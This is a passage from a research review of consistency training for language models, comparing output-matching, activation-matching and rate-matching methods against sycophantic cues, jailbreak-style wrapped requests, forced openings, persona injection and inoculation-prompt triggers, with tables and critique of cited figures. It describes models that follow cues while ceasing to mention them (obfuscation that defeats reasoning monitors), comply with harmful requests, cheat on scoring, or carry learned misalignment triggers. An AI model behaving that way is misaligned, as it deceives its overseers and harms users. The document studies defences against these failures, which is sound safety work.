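| Trained against suggested answers | 1.10 bits |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 0.76 bits |

Training against suggestions had no effect on sensitivity to rewording, though GPT-4's score shows that there was room to improve. This is the clearest negative result in the study, because the same training run made the model more resistant to most of the misleading cues. It fits the idea that the model learned to disregard text that pushes towards an answer. Most rewordings contain no such text, and they change the question itself, which the model needs in order to answer.

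The training also affected tasks where the model should go along with something that looks wrong, such as repeating a sentence word for word with its mistakes. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0% in the trained model, compared with 49.5% in the control. The researchers think the trained model had begun to ignore instructions that seemed misleading. General instruction-following didn't suffer as long as the training data included ordinary instructions, and the MT-Bench score stayed at about 8.4 out of 10. CoIN raised a similar concern that models might read instructions less closely. Here the effect was measurable, though a test of consistency alone would have missed it.

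### Rate matching on newer models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues later compared the method with one that trains internal states, mainly to test both against harmful pressure. Imran and colleagues came closest to replicating the held-out test, using two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They reversed the roles of the cues, training on the wrong argument and testing on five other cues, including the suggested answer. They trained on logic and common-sense questions and tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult set on which neither model got more than a fifth of the questions right.

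They worried about the part of the original method that trains the model to copy a whole response to a clean prompt. That response never mentions a cue, so the training penalises any mention of one. A model could learn to stop mentioning the user's opinion while still following it. Researchers call this obfuscation, and it matters because people read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced its answer.

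Rate matching therefore trains only the final choice. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let *p* be the share of cued responses that choose the suggested wrong option and *p*<sub>ref</sub> the share of clean ones. Each cued response then gets the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where *T* is 1 if the response chose that option and 0 if not. Suppose the model chooses it 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. As the two shares approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero. The wording of the reasoning doesn't enter the formula.

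The results for the two methods, each compared with the untrained model, were as follows.

| | Copying the clean response | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell, and by more than with rate matching | Fell |
| Following held-out cues, Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | Fell by a similar amount |
| Following held-out cues, GPT-OSS-20B | No reliable change on average | Fell |
| Mentioning held-out cues when they changed the answer | Fell sharply in both models | No significant fall on any cue |

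The 2024 method's benefit carried over to other cues in one of the two newer models. In the other, GPT-OSS-20B, training made the model significantly more likely to follow a planted answer, which cancelled its gains on other cues. This is another case of negative transfer. The planted answer was the only cue in the test that spanned more than one conversation turn, and it also gave one of the weaker results with GPT-3.5.

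After copying clean responses, GPT-OSS-20B was about as likely as before to follow the held-out cues overall, but much less likely to mention them when it did. The controls show that ordinary fine-tuning wasn't the cause. The 2024 experiment could hardly have detected this drop in mentions, because GPT-3.5 already almost never mentioned the cues. Imran and colleagues counted even indirect references as mentions, so someone monitoring the model in practice may lose less than their figures suggest. Rate matching had some of the same problem, since GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often after it.

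Imran and colleagues measure cue-following by counting the questions on which the model picked the suggested option with the cue but not without it, using one response to each prompt. This differs from the biased reasoning rate, and on very hard questions much of what it counts is chance. A model that picks a given wrong option 15% of the time with or without the cue would have a biased reasoning rate of zero, but would still be counted as switching on 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%, of questions. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this noise, which makes reductions look smaller than they are and may partly explain why theirs were smaller than those of 2024. Their own explanation, which they haven't tested, is that the training questions were much easier than the test questions.

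They also trained on two cues at once, the wrong argument and wrongly labelled examples. The two methods again reduced the influence of held-out cues by similar amounts, and copying clean responses again suppressed mentions of the cue far more than the other method did. They left out option position because its scoring doesn't fit their measure, so they did not retest the 2024 failure on position.

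Copying clean responses took about 2,000 questions to have a significant effect, while rate matching took 64 questions but more than 16,000 sampled responses.

### Cues that are right half the time

*Treat Bias as Noise* uses reinforcement learning with a different safeguard, which makes each cue equally likely to support the right or the wrong answer. If every cue in training pointed to a wrong answer, a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, even when the user is right. The reward penalises errors that follow the cue but gives no extra credit for agreeing with a correct cue. The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on only the bandwagon cue, a claim that most people choose a certain option. The reported gains extended beyond the training domain, and accuracy held steady when the cue was right.

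The 2024 method guards against the same mistake more simply, by training the model to give the clean response whichever letter the user suggests. Imran and colleagues found that cues caused few switches away from the suggested option compared with switches towards it.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used a related method to reduce political bias. They rewarded Qwen3-14B for treating matched requests from opposite political sides alike, for example requests to criticise two different religions. On a separate test of even-handedness with different prompt templates, its score rose from 82% to 98%. The two requests in a pair have different correct responses, so the method doesn't train the model to give the same response when the prompt changes. The experiment tests carry-over to other measures of political bias, not to other misleading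 cues. The training also rewarded full answers over refusals and hedging. A model that only stopped refusing would treat both sides more alike on that test, so some of the 16-point gain may come from greater willingness to answer.

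## Training against one kind of harmful pressure and testing on others

A model can get an exam question wrong because the user suggested a wrong answer. Other additions to a prompt do more damage, because they lead a model to help with a request it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model behaves well on a clean prompt and badly on the same prompt with something added, so the developer trains it to treat the two prompts alike. If the two problems also share a cause inside the model, training against one should protect against the other.

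In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of one model against three kinds of pressure and tested each copy on four. They report that some protection carried over and some training backfired. But several of their figures contradict each other, and their most striking example of backfiring is probably a labelling error.

### Matching internal states instead of words

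Their work extends a method from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared bias-augmented consistency training, which matches a model's outputs, with activation consistency training, which matches its internal states while it reads the prompt.

Each layer of a language model reads the hidden state of every token and adds to it. Researchers call the running states the residual stream. The loss compares these states on the altered prompt *x* with those of the original model on the clean prompt *x*₀:

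$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{t,\,\ell}{\text{mean}}\ \big\|\,h_{t,\ell}(x) - h^{\text{orig}}_{t,\ell}(x_0)\,\big\|^2$$

Here *h*<sub>t,ℓ</sub> is the hidden state of token *t* after layer ℓ. If two of its entries are 1.0 and 2.0 on the clean prompt and 1.4 and 1.7 on the altered one, they contribute 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 to the loss. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, since the added text has no counterpart in the clean prompt.

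Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked that a model's internal states carry the influence of a suggested answer. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts with a wrong suggestion and overwrote its internal states with those from the same prompts without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, so the influence passes through many layers.

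The two training methods did equally well against suggested answers, but matching outputs did better against wrapped requests, which are harmful requests surrounded by text that makes a refusal less likely. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, an average of 5.7% of attacks across two test sets succeeded after training to match outputs, compared with 38.1% after training to match internal states. The model trained to match outputs was also more cautious in general, answering 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the model trained to match internal states.

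The methods also change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give matching outputs on clean and altered prompts, its internal states on the two prompts moved further apart. Training it to match its internal states instead hardly reduced the loss on its outputs. Irpan and colleagues did not test whether either kind of training on suggested answers carried over to harmful requests, or the reverse.

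### More internal targets and more kinds of pressure

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which determines how much information each token draws from each earlier token, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. Gautam and colleagues designed a training loss for each part. Attention consistency training penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights on the clean and altered prompts, so the loss rises when a hint draws attention away from the question. MLP consistency training penalises differences in direction between the MLP's internal values on the two prompts.

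They applied all four methods to several kinds of pressure.

| Pressure | What it adds | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user's opinion in favour of a wrong option | Answer as if the user had given no opinion |
| Wrapped request | Text around a harmful request | Refuse |
| Forced opening | The first words of the model's own reply, written to sound like agreement | Refuse |
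| Repeated rejection | Up to 20 turns in which the user rejects every answer | Keep an even tone |
| Persona facts | Biographical facts about some person | Don't take on that person's identity |
| Learned trigger | A phrase that earlier training tied to harmful behaviour | Behave as if the phrase were absent |

Training on internal states worked best against suggested answers. Averaged over five models, it cut the biased reasoning rate to 2% of its original value when the target was attention, 4% when it was the residual stream and 19% when it was the MLP. Training to match outputs left the rate at 78%, a much weaker effect than in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

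Internal targets can't be used against a forced opening. A language model computes its state at each token from that token and the ones before it. The forced opening comes after the prompt, so the states within the prompt are the same with or without it, and the loss has nothing to correct. Matching outputs does act on the reply, and it reduced the extra compliance caused by forced openings to zero in both models tested.

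### Three trained copies and four tests

For the transfer test, Gautam and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They trained three sets of added weights, called adapters, with LoRA and evaluated each on every test.

| Training | Suggested answers | Harmful requests | Repeated rejection | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
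| Suggested answers (MLP) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Wrapped requests (outputs) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Repeated rejection (outputs) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Lower scores are meant to be better in every column. The suggested-answer score is the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before. The harmful-request score is the share of attacks that succeed on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. For repeated rejection, another language model rates from 0 to 10 how frustrated each reply sounds, and the score is the average over 20 turns of maths puzzles. The forced-opening score is the model's compliance rate when the opening is forced minus its rate when it isn't.

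Training on wrapped requests cut the suggested-answer ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training data contained no suggested answers. Gautam and colleagues think both pressures use confident, misleading text to steer the model towards the wrong instruction, so both need the same correction. But training the model to keep an even tone when users reject its answers seemed to raise compliance with harmful requests from 0.49 to 0.87. The researchers suggest the model learned to keep engaging calmly, which suits a user rejecting a good answer but not a dangerous request. Their general rule is that training carries over when two pressures need the same correction, and can make the model handle the second pressure worse when they need opposite ones.

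### A figure that probably has the wrong sign

In an appendix, Gautam and colleagues list the same two figures for the same training, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of harmful requests the model *refused*, which would mean that training for calm made the model much safer.

The appendix is more believable. It describes the change as a 38-point improvement and compares it with a control that reached 0.65. It also treats lower figures for the three internal-state methods, between 0.34 and 0.39, as a loss of safety, and the paper's introduction describes those methods as reducing refusal. *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, a post about the calm-trained model, also labels this measure as refusal. The mix-up would have been easy to make, because a model that refuses about half of all requests also complies with about half.

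The forced-opening column allows a rough check of whether the calm-trained model complied with 87% or 13% of harmful requests. A model's score in that column can't exceed one minus its compliance rate without the opening. At 87% compliance, the calm-trained model could score at most 0.13, but its score in the grid is 0.40, which is possible at 13% compliance. The check isn't conclusive, because the untrained model's figures (0.49 and 0.52) also add up to slightly more than one, so the two tests may have used different requests.

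The main example of negative transfer is therefore most likely an example of positive transfer.

### The one row with a control

The grid has no fine-tuning control, but the appendix has one for the calm-trained adapter. Gautam and colleagues trained another copy on the same number of ordinary instructions, with no consistency objective.

| Test | Untrained | Control | Trained for calm |
|---|---|---|---|
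| Frustration score, maths puzzles (lower is better) | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 |
| Harmful requests refused | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Wrong suggestions resisted | 0.650 | 0.740 | 0.708 |
| Alignment score, persona facts before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Alignment score, persona facts after the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 |

The control accounts for 16 of the 38 points gained on refusal, and the training itself accounts for the other 22. On wrong suggestions, ordinary instructions helped more than training for calm. Part of the control's gain came from learning to give a readable answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, unreadable answers fell from 26 out of 200 to 3.

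The persona tests give firmer evidence of negative transfer than the disputed figure. They put facts about a notorious person, such as Genghis Khan, into the prompt and score the replies from 0 to 100 on how well they keep to humane values. When the facts came after the question, training for calm lowered the average score by 29.8 points, while the control lowered it by 10. With training for calm, the score fell for all five personas, by 23 to 39 points. When the facts came before the question, the average score rose by about 10 points, though two-thirds of that rise came from a single persona.

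Gautam and colleagues suggest that facts placed after the question look like an instruction to play a role, and that the model had learned to cooperate with whatever the user asks. That explanation may be right, but it weakens their general rule. The model should ignore the persona in both versions of the test, yet training helped with one and hurt with the other.

Training for calm also made the model follow a wrong argument more often, by 14.4 points, on Chua and colleagues' eight-cue test. The average rate across all eight cues barely changed, rising from 30.9 to 33.0 points, compared with 30.7 for the control.

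### Does a shared correction explain the grid?

The fall from 1.00 to 0.42, which best supports the rule, came from an adapter that didn't learn its own task. Training on wrapped requests changed the attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.51 on ClearHarm, and from 0.34 to 0.33 and 0.29 to 0.37 on two other sets. The model didn't learn to resist wrapped requests, so its resistance to suggested answers can't have come from a general resistance to misleading text learned from those requests.

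Irpan and colleagues used the same method successfully on wrapped requests, so the adapter may have had too few training examples. Gautam and colleagues had 164 usable requests for this model after filtering, while Irpan and colleagues had 830 to 1,330 examples for each of theirs.

The 0.42 is also surprisingly good. When Gautam and colleagues directly trained the same model to match its outputs on suggested answers, its biased reasoning rate fell from 0.267 to 0.177, a ratio of 0.66. Training on a different pressure would thus have worked better than training on the tested one. The column may also mix ratios with raw rates. Its 0.04 for MLP training matches the model's rate after that training, 0.039, whereas the ratio would be about 0.15. If the 0.42 were also a raw rate, it would be higher than the untrained model's 0.267. Gautam and colleagues describe it as a reduction, so it is probably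 a ratio, but the column needs checking before anyone relies on it.

All three adapters seem to help against forced openings, which the rule would not predict for such different kinds of training. The column would look much the same if any fine-tuning made the model less vulnerable, and only a control could show whether that is the cause. The baseline of 0.52 is also in doubt. In another test of forced openings, this model's baseline was 0.36, and 0.52 was the baseline of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two tests used different requests, so the match may be a coincidence. But against a baseline of 0.36, the three trained copies, at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.40, would show no transfer.

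The repeated-rejection column is more trustworthy, because its untrained and calm-trained figures agree with the appendix. In that column, training on wrapped requests lowered the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81, far below the control's 3.20. This is the largest transfer in the grid, though Gautam and colleagues don't discuss it. One possible reason is that the model was trained on its own refusals, which are probably even in tone, and the test measures tone.

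The training method predicts the scores in this column better than the training pressure does. Both adapters trained on outputs brought the score below 1, including the one that never saw a rejection. The adapter trained on the MLP raised it to 5.91. When Gautam and colleagues trained on rejection itself with the three internal targets, the scores rose to between 5.31 and 6.11. The grid doesn't separate the two factors, because the only adapter trained on suggested answers is also the only one trained on an internal target. A fairer design would train every method on every pressure.

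### One persona and forty-three others

Two further experiments test near transfer, from one member of a family to others. In one, Gautam and colleagues trained a model on prompts with facts about Adolf Hitler and tested it on 44 personas, 43 of them new. The 24 harmful personas were dictators, criminals and fictional villains, and the 20 benign ones were people such as Marie Curie and Mozart. The table shows the results for prompts with the most facts. "Adopted" is how often the model spoke as the persona, and the alignment score runs from 0 to 100.

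| Training | Harmful: adopted | Harmful: alignment | Benign: adopted | Benign: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| Outputs | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLP | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Attention | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Residual stream | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

Training the model to match outputs gave perfect scores on every persona, and so did a version trained on facts about Gandhi. The model had evidently learned not to adopt a persona from such facts, whoever they described.

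However, all four test questions, two about identity and two about values, were among the 19 used in training, so the model had been trained to give its normal answer to each. Its alignment score was exactly 100 for every persona, and the MLP-trained model's was exactly 60 for each of the 20 benign personas, which suggests nearly fixed answers. The experiment shows that these answers hold up when the persona changes, but not that the training protects the model on other questions. Gautam and colleagues also list persona facts placed after the question among the attacks that no current consistency method stops.

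### Reworded triggers

The other near-transfer experiment has a stronger design. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting reduces this by training with a system prompt that describes the harmful trait. The model associates the trait with that prompt and mostly behaves well without it, but the prompt becomes a trigger. When the researchers restored it, 28.9 to 40.4% of responses from three open models were misaligned.

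In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah collected 200 responses from each model without the prompt. To stop the prompt from triggering misalignment, they then trained the model to give those same responses with the prompt in place. This reduced misalignment under the original trigger to nearly zero, while training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced it only partly.

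They also tried 17 prompts that the consistency training hadn't used, including paraphrases of the trigger and role descriptions that only hinted at the trait. After training on extreme sports, misalignment was at most 3% on every paraphrase and hint. With medical and financial advice, it was at most 4% and 2%, respectively, on every prompt except one that told the model outright that it was evil. That prompt still produced misaligned responses 11 to 17% of the time, but it is a poor test of the trigger because the original models averaged 60.1% under it before any harmful fine-tuning.

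This is good evidence of transfer to held-out wordings because the experiment included a fine-tuning control and trained the model on one exact phrase. However, inoculation prompting alone already kept misalignment low on many of the 17 prompts, so transfer isn't needed to explain some of the low rates. A reader of the post worried that the model might learn to ignore system instructions in general. Gautam and Shah accepted that it might ignore instructions about giving harmful advice, but they haven't measured the effect on other instructions. Chua and colleagues saw a similar side effect in their model, which became worse at following instructions that looked like mistakes.

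### One pathway, or one pressure

If training against different pressures changed a model in the same way internally, that would explain why protection carries over. Gautam and colleagues looked for such common structure in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model than the one in the grid. They measured how each kind of training moved its internal states on 300 exam questions:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_x\big[\,h_{\text{trained}}(x) - h_{\text{untrained}}(x)\,\big]$$

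They then compared these movements by cosine similarity. The three methods with internal targets had an average similarity to one another of about 0.75 at the attention output of layer 13 and 0.79 at the MLP output. Output matching had a similarity near zero to all three in that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a later one. A control trained on ordinary instructions didn't share the three methods' common direction either.

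Gautam and colleagues then took the questions that the trained model got right and the untrained model got wrong by following the suggestion. On these questions, they copied a single internal state from layer 26 of the model trained on its residual stream into the untrained model. This restored the right answer on 78% of them, so much of the effect of training passes through that one state.

They also found that cancelling the shift in the residual stream at any middle layer removed nearly all of each method's effect, and concluded that all four methods work through the residual stream. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because later layers get information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, so almost any change made in earlier layers would pass this test.

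Output training may have moved the model's states in a separate direction simply because it didn't work on this small model. The rate of reasoning biased by suggested answers was 0.520 before output training and 0.524 after, while the other three methods brought it below 0.04. Irpan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of a real difference, because both of their methods worked on the same model.

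The main limit for studying transfer is that all four copies were trained on suggested answers. The shared direction shows that several methods reach a similar solution for that one pressure. Testing whether one method reaches similar solutions for several pressures would require comparing the directions after training on suggested answers, wrapped requests and repeated rejection. In Liu and Chu's approximation, protection should carry over to the extent that different pressures move the states in the same direction.

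### Copying a model that already misbehaves

Every method in the grid trains the model to behave as it does on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused in their clean form, because otherwise they could have made it consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani measured what happens without that safeguard (Africa also worked on the transfer grid). Their 602 runs used 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each deliberately given one of four faults. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for the two methods, out of seven, that use pairs of clean and altered prompts.

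| Fault in the model before training | Matching the residual stream | Matching outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on how its work is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a coincidental cue | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Confirming users' wrong sums | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The researchers attribute the result for the wrong sums to the model's existing habit of agreeing with users. The model does this on the clean prompts too, so the training copies the habit to more prompts. Cheating varied much more from one response to the next, and they think such unstable behaviour is easier to train away. Llama models already tuned to follow instructions showed almost no increase in sycophancy, with an average change of −0.2 points, compared with +19.8 for the base models. This may be why the result differs from Irpan and colleagues' result, since their models mostly gave sound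 answers to clean prompts.

As a control, Africa and Mani trained the model on its own most likely response to each prompt, without any consistency step. This lowered the rate at which it confirmed wrong sums by only 0.7 points, so fine-tuning on a model's own responses doesn't by itself cause the increase. They also tested methods that generate or select training responses, and these methods raised the rate by less than the two in the table did.

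Compliance with harmful requests, which the training didn't target, also increased. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of this compliance, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The rise is small in absolute terms, and because this test had no control, it could come from the additional fine-tuning rather than from training for consistency.
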